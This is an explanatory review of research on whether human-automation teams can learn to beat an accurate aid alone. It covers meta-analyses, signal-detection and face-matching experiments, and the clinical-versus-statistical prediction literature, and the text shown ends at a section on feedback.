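# Can human-automation teams learn to outperform automation alone?

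## What is compared and how the shortfall is measured

A human-automation team is a person and an automated aid working on the same task, usually with the person making the final decision. The aid can be anything from a simple alarm to a generative AI model, as long as it gives the person a judgement or recommendation on a case. Psychologists were modelling such pairs in the 1980s, and studies of AI systems now call them human-AI combinations. When the aid is accurate, studies usually find that the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone. Researchers still dispute whether practice or training could enable the pair to outperform the aid alone.

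The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which statistically pools many experiments, illustrates the pattern with an experiment on fake hotel reviews. People had to decide whether the writer of a review had really stayed at the hotel. The AI alone was right on 73% of reviews, people alone on 55%, and people working with the AI on 69%.

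Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran the original study with online workers, 25 to a condition, each judging 30 reviews. The "AI" was a mock-up that gave every participant who used it 22 right answers and 8 wrong ones, although the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate. One group worked without it, a second saw its outputs, and a third saw its outputs and, on the kinds of review where it did badly, a note giving its accuracy for that kind. The 69% seems to be the third group's accuracy. That group did better than the unaided workers, with a confidence interval of 6 to 22 points for the difference, but the second group did not do significantly better. The 69% amounts to nearly 21 right answers out of 30, compared with 16 or 17 for an unaided person and the 22 that anyone would have got by accepting every output.

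These figures give three baselines for judging a team (T). *Human alone* (H) is people's accuracy without the aid, which was 55%. *Automation alone* (A) is the accuracy of the aid's outputs without human review, which was 73%. The strictest baseline is the higher of the two, so for the fake reviews it is also 73%. A team shows *augmentation* if it beats the human alone (T > H). It shows *synergy*, which some researchers call complementarity, if it beats both the human alone and the automation alone (T > max(H, A)). The fake-review workers achieved augmentation but not synergy.

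The same study found synergy on a different task, which used photographs of birds. The mock-up was again 73% accurate, while people alone reached 81% and the team reached 90%. But these people were already more accurate than their aid, so beating it was not hard for them. It is harder when the aid is more accurate than its user, and automation alone is then also the strictest baseline.

(The vocabulary is not quite settled. Vaccaro and colleagues keep "negative synergy" for a team that does worse than both its members, while other researchers use it for any team below the better one. The fake-review team would count only under the looser usage.)

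A study that compares only aided with unaided performance cannot detect the shortfall. On the fake reviews, it would have reported a rise from 55% to 69%, and a reader could easily have concluded that a person with the AI was the best arrangement available. The gain over the human alone is also a poor measure of how well people use the aid, because a good enough aid produces a gain even when people use it carelessly. For example, a person who is right 55% of the time could toss a coin on each case to choose between their own answer and that of a 99% accurate aid. They would average 77%, which is 22 points above their own accuracy and 22 points below the aid's.

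Most studies of generative AI nevertheless compare teams only with humans alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, an automated update of the earlier work, collected 1,955 effect sizes for this comparison. Only 171 of them, under 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. When a task has right and wrong answers, researchers can easily get this measurement by scoring the AI's outputs on the same cases. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, people worry about what happens when the AI is wrong, but much less about what happens when it is right and the human disagrees.

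### The standard experiment

In a typical laboratory study of this question, the participant makes a long series of decisions between two options. An aid of known reliability (the share of cases on which it is correct) gives its answer on each, and the participant makes the final decision. In AI research too, the human decided after receiving the algorithm's input in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024.

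Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked 40 adults to imagine they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into a blue and an orange strain. Each sample was a square of random dots in which every pixel had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the difference was visible but slight. They told participants that an automated aid was correct 93% of the time and that participants were free to disagree with it. On aided trials, the aid's answer and a number showing the strength of its evidence appeared for a second before the image did. After each response, participants saw "Correct!" or "Incorrect!".

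Each participant did 50 practice trials without the aid and 50 with it, then 100 scored trials of each kind. Half the participants took the aided block first, so that general improvement at judging dots would not favour either condition. Participants were right about 84% of the time without the aid and about 90% with it, some three points below what they would have scored by always copying its answer.

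*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a later experiment with 127 participants, which varied both the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task between groups. It compared teams' performance with the predictions of an optimal strategy for using the aid. This is a more demanding standard than automation alone, because an ideal user would combine their own evidence with the aid's and beat both. A team found to be "suboptimal" could therefore still outperform the aid, even if it failed to use much of the person's own evidence.

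### Sensitivity, or d'

Percentage correct can overstate skill. If 5 bags in 100 contain a weapon, a screener who waves every bag through is right 95% of the time but detects no weapons. Researchers therefore often report sensitivity (d', or "d-prime"), which measures how well a person, an aid or a team distinguishes two states, such as weapon and no weapon, independent of any bias towards one answer.

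The calculation needs two rates. Take "orange" as the thing to detect. The hit rate is the share of orange samples that the participant calls orange, and the false-alarm rate is the share of blue samples that the participant also calls orange. The function z turns each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, and then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

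A screener who never raises an alarm has an alarm rate of zero for both dangerous and harmless bags, and so has no sensitivity.

Bartlett and McCarley's aid illustrates what d' means. Their program drew a value for each orange sample from a bell curve centred on +1.5, and for each blue sample from one centred on −1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The aid answered "orange" when the value was above zero. The centres are 3 standard deviations apart, and that distance is d'. About 93% of each curve falls on the correct side of zero, so a d' of 3 means about 93% correct, given equal base rates (as many orange samples as blue) and no bias towards either answer. Under the same conditions, a d' of 0 is guessing, 2 is about 84% correct, and 5 is close to perfect.

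In their first experiment, the aid raised the average hit rate from 0.82 to 0.90 and cut the false-alarm rate from 0.14 to 0.10. Calculated from those averages, d' rose from about 2.0 to about 2.6, while the aid's own d' was 3.

Neither d' nor plain accuracy accounts for how serious a mistake is. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a rare kind of error may do enormous harm. A human who prevents a few of those errors could be worth including even if the team's average accuracy is lower than the aid's. Most of the experiments weight all errors equally, so their results apply only to accuracy in that narrow sense.

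### Comparing one experiment with another

Some studies report percentages, others d', others minutes or ratings of quality. Meta-analyses put them on one scale with Hedges' g, a standardised difference:

g = (team mean − baseline mean) ÷ pooled standard deviation,

with a small correction because the raw ratio runs too high in small samples. A positive g means that the team did better than the baseline; where a low score is good, as with completion times, the analysts flip the sign. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

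Dividing by the standard deviation makes g hard to convert back into points. A team four points below its aid has a g of roughly −0.4 if the pooled standard deviation is 10 points, and −0.2 if it is 20. The pooled results against the better of human and AI, −0.23 in the 2024 meta-analysis and −0.35 in the 2026 one, are small-to-medium shortfalls in standard deviation units and do not measure how many decisions went wrong. They are also averages over people, so some individuals may score above the baseline even when the average is below it.

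### Where the points are lost

A team's score differs from its aid's score only when the person departs from the aid's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice and *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice. These are the two errors among four possible outcomes, since the advice can be correct or incorrect and the person can accept or reject it.

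| | Person accepts the aid's answer | Person departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | Correct acceptance: the team is right | Wrong override (under-reliance): the team is wrong |
| **Aid is wrong** | Over-reliance: the team is wrong | Correct override: the team is right, provided the person's own answer is |

The condition in the last cell matters only when there are more than two possible answers. For example, someone choosing among ten bird species may rightly reject the aid's answer but then choose another wrong one.

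For two-way decisions the table gives a simple piece of bookkeeping:

team accuracy = aid accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides,

with both kinds of override counted as shares of all cases. The team beats its aid if, and only if, correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. On the fake reviews the balance was about four points negative. A worker who corrected three of the mock-up's 8 errors but overturned four of its 22 right answers would have ended on 21, close to the observed average.

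How often people follow the aid is therefore a poor guide to the team's accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. The team is right every time if the person overrides only the AI's errors, but only a third of the time if the person overrides only its correct answers.

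Real users tend to make both mistakes. In five experiments on matching photographs of faces, summarised in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants overturned correct decisions by a simulated face-recognition system and also let its errors stand. With the system's help they were more accurate than they had been alone, but less accurate than the system by itself.

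Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), participants first answer unaided, and over-reliance means switching from a correct answer to the aid's wrong one. This measures only the harm caused by the advice, whereas the broader definition also counts errors that people would have made anyway. The narrower definition can't be applied to Bartlett and McCarley's data because their participants saw the aid's judgement before the sample and never gave an initial answer. Rates of over-reliance under the two definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

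### Practice, feedback and training

*Practice* is repeated work with the aid, without instruction in how to use it. *Outcome feedback* is information about the correct answer, given after a case. Practice may or may not include outcome feedback. Without it, a person can become quicker and more comfortable with an aid without learning anything about when it fails. *Training* is deliberate instruction or exercises on when and how to use the aid.

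In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and coded practice trials and outcome feedback as separate features. An experiment can have some of these features and lack the rest. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had practice and feedback on every trial, but beyond the opening instructions nobody taught them when to trust the aid. The notes in the fake-review study are a borderline case. They described the mock-up's weaknesses, as a trainer might, but they appeared beside the review at the moment of decision, so they were as much a change to the display as a lesson.

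Practice can also improve two different skills. Participants may get better at the task itself, such as telling real reviews from invented ones, which raises the human-alone baseline too. They may also get better at spotting when the aid is likely to be wrong. If team scores rise over a session, researchers cannot tell which skill improved unless they measure unaided performance again.

Rising scores also do not show that the person has begun to contribute, because someone who learns to accept every output ends up with exactly the aid's accuracy. If the fake-review workers had climbed from 69% to 73%, the aid's own score, the most likely explanation would have been that they had learned to stop overriding the aid. That improvement would be real and useful, but a result above 73% would require correct overrides to outnumber wrong ones. The question is therefore whether the same people with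 the same aid can, after practice or training, exceed the aid alone. Holding the people and the aid constant excludes two easier ways to raise the score, hiring stronger experts and building a better machine.

Where law, ethics or safety requires a human to approve automated decisions, patients or passengers get the team's accuracy, however accurate the aid would be alone. Better decisions can justify the approval step only if practice or training can make the team more accurate than the aid; otherwise the step needs another justification. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports researchers' warning that good AI and a brief training are not enough.

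## How often teams fall short of automation alone

### The pooled results

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, all of which reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and described 106 experiments. Many experiments had several conditions, so there were 370 effect sizes in total.

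The average team outperformed the human alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but did worse than the better of the human and the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures these researchers chose, using the stronger partner alone would have been better on average.

The average combines two very different results. When the human alone was better than the AI, teams tended to beat both (g = +0.46), but when the AI alone was better, teams fell short of it by g = −0.54, more than twice the overall figure. The second result is more relevant here because the question of whether practice could help arises mainly when an aid is more accurate than its user.

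Part of the reason may be that the human nearly always made the final decision. People who are better than their AI can match the stricter baseline by keeping their own answers, and they gain whenever they accept a good correction. People who are worse than their AI have to give up their own answer in most disagreements just to match it. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest, as a further explanation, that people who are good at a task are better at telling when to trust the AI. Pooled averages can't test this because they don't show which outputs people accepted.

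The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the estimate was positive (+0.19), but it was based on only 34 effect sizes and its interval included zero. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no detectable difference. Publication bias is unlikely to explain the shortfall, since journals would presumably have favoured experiments in which teams outperformed the better partner.

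Most of those experiments used conventional AI, not generative models. In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents for almost all of the work. The agents followed citation links from an initial set of papers, screened 15,495 records, looked for the full text of 2,403 and extracted figures from the 420 papers that qualified. Hardly any of these papers had been in the earlier meta-analysis. Across the 1,955 effect sizes, teams again did better than humans alone (g = +0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 that also had a score for the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

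The intervals around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, and the figures come from different experiments, so the difference between them doesn't show that the shortfall is growing. Removing eight outlying experiments from the newer set brings its figure to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero. The update does add evidence that teams still fell short of automation alone after the technology changed.

Its analysis of moderators (study features associated with larger or smaller effects) is more tentative. Teams gained more over the human alone when the AI was the stronger partner, as expected, since there was more to gain. The AI was much stronger than the humans in decision tasks but about equal to them in creation tasks, so the difference between deciding and creating in the 2024 results may partly reflect which partner was stronger. Online crowdworkers benefited less than other participants. Explanations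 were associated with larger gains over the human alone, which the earlier meta-analysis had not found, and dividing the work between human and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. But the researchers tested each feature separately without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the differences as ideas to test in future experiments.

The main result rests on 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments with an AI baseline, while the comparison with humans alone draws on 451 experiments. Researchers who score the AI by itself may well choose different tasks from those who don't. Automated extraction could also have introduced errors. A second agent, from a different family of models, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, and it agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions.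 The authors' own checks were equally small, and they say that larger independent audits are still needed, including for eligible studies that the agents missed.

Some experiments produced clear synergy and others large losses. About 94% of the variation between effects in the 2026 comparison with the better partner, and about 98% in the 2024 one, reflected real differences rather than chance in sampling. The pooled g therefore doesn't show how often teams fall short, and a hospital or a bank could not predict its own result from it.

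### Seven ways of combining two judgements

A mineral-sorting task illustrates how people lose these points. Bartlett and McCarley used each participant's unaided sensitivity and the aid's (a d' of 3, or 93% correct) to calculate the d' that the pair would reach under seven rules for combining the two. They compared these predictions with what the participants achieved. The table pools their three experiments, for which they recruited 113 people.

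| Rule | How the pair reaches its answer | Predicted d' minus actual d' |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the strength of the person's evidence and the aid's, with more weight on the more sensitive of the two | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | The same average, with equal weights | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | After the aid answers, the person requires less evidence to agree and more to disagree, by the ideal amount | 0.69 |
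| No/no | Answer "blue" only if both judge the sample blue, otherwise "orange" | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Whichever of the two is more sensitive decides every case | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | In a disagreement, the person gives way 93% of the time, a rate equal to the aid's reliability | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | In a disagreement, the person gives way half the time | −0.27 |

Optimal weighting sets the ceiling. If the person and the aid make their mistakes independently, the best possible team has

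d'(team) = √(d'(person)² + d'(aid)²).

For a person with a d' of 2 and an aid with a d' of 3, this comes to 3.6. To reach this level, the person must know how strong the aid's evidence is, as well as its answer, and weigh that properly against their own impression of the dots. Participants were a full unit of d' below this level.

The "best decides" row is the relevant comparison with automation alone. A participant less sensitive than the aid would follow this rule by copying all of the aid's answers, without looking at the samples, and would match the aid's d'. On average, participants scored 0.29 below this benchmark, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.41. This modest gap, about three percentage points, appeared in all three experiments.

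Participants' scores fell between coin flip and probability matching, the two least efficient rules, and closer to probability matching. This doesn't mean that people gave way to the aid in 93% of disagreements. Bartlett and McCarley checked by measuring how far the aid's answer shifted participants' *response criterion*, the amount of evidence they needed before calling a sample orange. Once the aid has answered "orange", a sensible user needs little evidence to call the sample orange. Participants shifted in that direction, but only about half as far as the best use of the aid required, and much less than probability matching predicted.

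Two accounts of their behaviour fitted the data almost equally well. In one, people consistently moved their criterion too little. In the other, each person deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, with the shares spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the first account, partly because it seems unlikely that people would have no common tendency, and partly because earlier research had found people similarly slow to adjust when the odds or the stakes change. The difference matters for training because someone who moves their criterion too little overrides the aid mainly when their own impression is strong, so they are already selective and only need to override it less often. Someone who defers at a fixed rate overrides the aid however unsure they are.

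The second and third experiments ruled out some easy remedies. In the first, participants knew that a higher number beside the aid's answer, as in "Orange 2.14", meant it was more likely to be right. They could have followed the aid when the number was high and relied on their own judgment when it was low. The second experiment removed the number, and aided performance was no worse. People seem to have ignored it, possibly to save effort. The third experiment restored the number, and participants won or lost five points on every trial and saw a running total. That made no clear difference either, though they were paid the same whatever they scored.

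In the doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) tried other ways of presenting the aid's evidence, including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. Teams remained highly inefficient with all of them. They approached the optimum only as the aid became less reliable, when the best policy is increasingly to ignore it.

### Baggage and faces

People screening simulated baggage used an aid far less efficiently than the people sorting coloured dots had, even though their task was closer to real work. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for a knife in X-ray images of passengers' bags, again with a 93%-reliable aid. Over three experiments, the researchers varied when the aid's verdict appeared relative to the image, how certain participants were about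 the target, and how often a knife was present. None of these changes made much difference, and the teams' performance was closest to that of the coin-flip rule.

When there are only two possible answers, the coin-flip rule puts the team's accuracy exactly midway between the person's and the aid's. The team keeps any answer the person and the aid agree on, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to prevail. A team at the midpoint gets only half the gain it could have had by copying the aid.

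This gives a quick way to read the face-matching experiments. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, asked online participants whether two photographs showed the same person. Everyone judged 84 pairs alone. They then judged another 84, and some of them saw the verdict of a facial recognition system on each pair before answering. The verdicts came from a real algorithm, which had in fact made no mistakes on this test, so the researchers planted errors on the pairs that it had found closest. These are the results for the accurate versions of the system in the first four experiments:

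| What participants saw or knew | System alone | People unaided | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" or "different", accuracy stated | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| The same, plus a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| "Same" or "different", accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Told only that it would be right on "most" trials | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |

All four groups improved but finished slightly below the midpoint, while control groups without the system did not improve. In the first row, the system made two mistakes in 84 pairs and the people using it made about 14, even though they knew it was right 97.6% of the time. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) formally compared the same data with the joint-decision models and similarly found that the teams resembled the least efficient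 models.

In a fifth experiment, Carragher and Hancock tested whether people missed the system's mistakes because they could not see them. They put some of the errors on the easiest pairs, which more than 89% of people judge correctly when alone. Participants still accepted many of these errors and overruled many correct verdicts. They were able to catch these errors, but often did not once they had seen the system's answer.

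A later study by the same laboratory, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, gave individuals an easier test and a system that was right on 38 of 40 pairs (95%). The 160 participants averaged 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the system. Calculated from the averages, the typical participant corrected about one of the system's two errors and overturned between two and three of its 38 right answers. Before the aided part began, 127 of the 160 predicted that they would score below 95%, although they had just learned that the system would not score below that.

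Even so, 37 people beat the system, 15 of them without making a mistake. Another 37 equalled it, only eight of them by accepting every verdict. The system made two errors, so beating it meant a net gain of one or two decisions. If all 160 people had had the same 91.3% chance of being right on every pair, about 20 of them would have scored 39 or 40 out of 40 by luck. But the people who equalled or beat the system had been better at the task beforehand (85.7% unaided, compared with 79.2% for the rest), and people who trusted the system more tended to score higher with its help. Some of the 37 who beat the system therefore probably had a real advantage, but the study did not retest them to see whether they would beat it again. Three participants who had made no mistakes unaided made one, two and three with the system's help, on a different set of pairs.

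### What the finding covers

The evidence for a shortfall is strongest for decisions between fixed options, in which the person and the aid both judge the whole case. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from decision tasks. Only about 10% came from creation tasks, and those showed no sign of an average loss.

It also depends on the aid being more accurate than the person. Carragher and Hancock gave some participants a system that was right on only 54.8% of pairs. These participants easily outscored the system, but only by matching their accuracy when working alone, about 74%. Their result counts as beating the automation even though the automation didn't help them.

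Many of the participants were students or online workers with no professional experience of the task. Their inexperience may matter less than it seems, since the 2024 meta-analysis also included studies of doctors and found no significant difference between types of participant. Their limited time with the aid is a more serious concern. Bartlett and McCarley's sessions lasted 45 minutes and included 150 aided trials, with feedback after each. The face-matching studies took less than 20 minutes on average. Neither meta-analysis measured how teams change over months of work. Berger and colleagues have since regrouped the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis by whether people received feedback. In the study of trust and face matching, participants saw three worked examples and then 40 verdicts, two of them wrong, and never learned which two.

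## The view that practice will not reverse the result

Experiments that last under an hour cannot show whether people would eventually learn to outperform a good aid. Those who doubt it can point to older research in which professionals, some with many years of experience, still predicted less accurately than simple formulas. Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, suggests that people may fail to outperform an accurate aid because they adjust their own judgement too little when it gives them its answer.

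### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists call a prediction *clinical* when a person weighs the facts of a case in their head, and *statistical* when a fixed rule combines them. The rule can be crude. In a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, the sociologist Burgess scored each case by counting favourable and unfavourable factors from a list of 21. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole, but they were much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

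By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on the subject, about 20 studies had compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula, and the clinicians had not clearly won any. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) collected 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8. A "clear" difference was one at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found a 13% advantage for statistical methods in their most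 stringent sample.

The most discouraging result about practice is that clinicians' experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula, and their years of professional education made no difference.

These studies compare a person with a formula, whereas a human-automation team has both. Practitioners often reply to the research that they use both methods. Grove and Meehl answer with an example. If the formula predicts that a dental school applicant will do well and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school must still either admit or reject him. Having both predictions therefore helps only if the committee knows when to overrule the formula.

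### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override. A sociologist uses an equation to predict who will go to the cinema, and it gives a probability of 0.84 that Professor X will go on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his femur a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so nobody would stand by the prediction. Each such fact is too rare for anyone to build into a formula, but there are many kinds, and together they could affect a sizeable group of cases.

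Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians see too many exceptions like the broken leg for the example to justify keeping a human in charge. If clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate than the formula overall. The studies show that they are not, so clinicians must be wrong more often than right when they depart from it.

A real broken leg is an unusually clear reason to overrule a formula, because anyone can verify the cast and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast stays at home. When a parole board overrules a formula because a prisoner seems to have changed, it can't be sure of the change or of its effect on reoffending. Grove and Meehl add that people remember the times they caught a formula's mistake and forget the times they overruled a correct prediction.

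An exception to a formula can look more persuasive than it is. At the University of Oregon, the psychologist Robyn Dawes had found that a formula could screen out many applicants to the graduate programme without losing anyone the admissions committee would have accepted. He told his colleagues that they would now see only the applicants who passed, but he secretly included any rejected applicant who seemed to have a particular strength that grades and test scores did not capture. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that nobody noticed, and that none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength. A reader who looked at one file at a time could easily have taken that strength as a reason to overrule the formula.

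However, the arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. In the 64 studies where the two methods were about equal, it implies only that the clinicians' departures from the formula did about as much good as harm. It also covers clinicians who never saw the formula's prediction and so could not have overridden it. Grove and Meehl themselves also point out that many disagreements have nothing to do with special facts. The clinician may have given the ordinary facts the wrong weights, or weighed them differently on different days.

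Suppose a clinician departs from the formula in 100 cases. In 10 of them she has noticed something like a broken leg, and she is right in 8. In the other 90 she has merely been inconsistent, and she is right in 36. She is right in 44 of the 100 and so does worse than the formula, although her deliberate exceptions were worth making. Telling her to stop making those exceptions would lower her accuracy further. If research bore this out, Grove and Meehl would teach clinicians that the formula usually does better and that they should depart from it only on very strong grounds. In 1996 they knew of no study of the question.

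### Experts who see the formula's answer

A more direct test gives experts the statistical prediction and asks them to improve on it. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed 45 studies of clinical and statistical prediction and found that even clinicians who had the statistical prediction did worse than the formula alone. Dawes and colleagues cite his review and two experiments with similar results. In one, Goldberg (1968) gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in personality test profiles, and their judgements were less valid than the rule.

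In the other experiment, by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), participants picked the winners of past baseball "Most Valuable Player" awards from several candidates. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished highest in the standings had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball were more likely to remember who had actually won, but they still did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups averaged fewer than the 14 correct answers that the rule alone would have given.

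If this pattern is general, people who get better at a task could become worse partners for an accurate aid, because skill makes them more confident about when to overrule it. There is little evidence for this. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried combining person and aid in only a few contexts, and the face-matching studies found the opposite tendency, since the people who equalled or beat the system had been better at the task beforehand.

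### Moving the cutoff too little

The clinical studies count wrong overrides but do not explain how people come to make them. In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed a mechanism, now known as the *contingent cutoff* model, in which a person lowers their cutoff for saying "yes" (the response criterion of the mineral-sorting experiments) after the aid says "yes" and raises it after the aid says "no".

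The mineral-sorting task shows how far the cutoff should move when a person who is right 84% of the time alone (a d' of 2) gets advice from an aid that is right 93% of the time. Blue and orange samples are equally common, and the person and the aid make their errors independently. Before any advice, the person should say "orange" whenever the dots look more orange than blue. Once the aid has answered "orange", the odds are about 13 to 1 that the sample is orange, so the person should say "blue" only if their own impression favours blue by more than 13 to 1.

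In standard deviations of the person's own impressions, the best move is

shift = ln(r ÷ (1 − r)) ÷ d',

where r is the aid's reliability and d' is the person's own sensitivity. Here it comes to about 1.3. Someone who makes this move every time corrects 2.7 of the aid's errors in every 100 cases and spoils 1.0 of its right answers, so the team reaches 94.7% and beats the aid. Someone who moves only half as far corrects more errors, about 4.5, but also spoils about 4.6 right answers. That team is back at the aid's own 93%, and any smaller move puts it below the aid.

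Participants in the mineral-sorting experiments moved their cutoffs, on average, about half as far as they should have, and they were correct only about 90% of the time. They would have scored higher if they had consistently moved their cutoffs that far, so the average size of the shift probably doesn't fully explain their errors.

*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) tested the model against alternatives in two experiments. Participants read numbers that tended to be higher or lower depending on whether a signal was present, and decided whether it was. One group had an easier version of the task. The paper compared three accounts of what people do. The first two, too small a shift and outright deference on some trials, had fitted the mineral-sorting data almost equally well. The third, in which people switch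 at random between the two, fitted best.

People therefore seem to use an aid inefficiently in more than one way. When they defer to it outright, they waste whatever they could have added, but the team is still as accurate as the aid on those trials. So if the team does worse than automation alone, it must be because of the other trials, where people give their own impressions too much weight.

### Better aids and harder tasks

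The formula for the shift requires the cutoff to move farther as r rises. The cutoff also has to move farther when the task is harder, because a smaller d' means that the person's own impressions should get less weight. People who adjust too little should therefore waste the most help when the aid is very good or the task is very hard, which is when they most need it.

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave participants an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's performance and the 60% aid did not. But people came close to the best possible use of the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the highly reliable ones. Their efficiency with the 60% aid shows little skill, because that aid is close to chance and people who underuse every aid will use it about as much as they should.

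*Leaving money on the table* also varied the difficulty of the task. Aided performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, and the loss of accuracy was substantial. The researchers conclude that people do not increase their dependence on an aid enough when the aid is better or the task is harder.

Both studies measured how far people were from optimal use of the automation, so predicting how a team would compare with automation alone takes another step. The table is for the same person, who is right 84% of the time alone, but who now always moves the cutoff by 0.65 standard deviations, half the ideal move for an aid that is right 93% of the time.

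| Aid alone | Ideal shift | Team, with a shift of 0.65 | Team minus aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.87 | 90.3% | +5.3 points |
| 93% | 1.29 | 92.8% | −0.2 points |
| 96% | 1.59 | 93.8% | −2.2 points |
| 99% | 2.30 | 94.7% | −4.3 points |

The person behaves the same way in every row. With the 85% aid, the team outperforms both the person and the aid, but with the 99% aid, it makes about five times as many errors as the aid would alone. Real users probably rely more on better aids, so the table shows an extreme case. But as long as they adjust too little, each improvement in the aid brings a smaller improvement in the team, and a team that now outperforms its aid may fall behind it.

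In-Mind also predicts that, for AI in general, the gap between potential and actual performance will widen as the systems improve. Its explanation is partly about motives. People act as if a system were less reliable than its published accuracy, and they take advice less readily when they think it comes from a machine. People with legal or ethical responsibility for a decision also want to contribute to it, and approving every output feels wrong to them. Practice with feedback might well correct people's low estimates of a system's reliability. It seems less likely to remove their wish to contribute, which does not rest on a factual mistake.

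### Brief exposure and long experience

The main weakness of this case is that it rests on how people currently use an aid and includes little evidence about how they could learn to use it. The laboratory studies were short, and the contingent cutoff model does not specify how far people shift their cutoff in response to the aid. A person who shifts it too little today could shift it farther after a month of seeing the errors their overrides cause. They would not need to learn which cases the aid is more likely to get wrong. In the example of the 93% aid, requiring stronger evidence before disagreeing is enough to raise the team from just below the aid to 1.7 points above it.

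The clinical studies included people with long experience, and their experience made no difference. But people learn little from experience if they never find out whether they were right. Dawes and colleagues make this point when they argue that formulas are easier to update than people. They write that clinical judges often get no systematic feedback, and that few clinical psychologists check a diagnosis against the patient's life years later. Those who do check may remember their original opinion as closer to the truth than it was. The studies therefore don't show that experience would make no difference to a person who saw the aid's answer, their own answer and the correct one for each case.

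The mineral-sorting experiments offer some support for this view, because participants saw the correct answer after every trial and still ended up less accurate than the aid. But their 150 aided trials would have contained only about ten errors by the aid, so they had few chances to see an override succeed. A more accurate aid would provide even fewer chances, with only one or two errors in 150 trials at 99% reliability.

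## The view that teams have not been given a chance to learn

People can't learn when an aid tends to fail unless someone tells them which of its outputs were wrong. The 2024 meta-analysis found that teams did worse on average than the better of the human and the AI, but Berger and colleagues argue that most of its experiments didn't give participants this feedback. If they are right, the shortfall was measured mostly among beginners, and people who had the chance to learn their aid's strengths and weaknesses might do better.

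### What the participants were given

Six of the researchers went back to all 74 studies and coded the design of every experimental condition, with two people coding each one independently. The typical participant came for a single session, had no practice trials and never found out the right answers. The median number of cases per participant was 30. Every experiment took place in a laboratory or online, not in a workplace.

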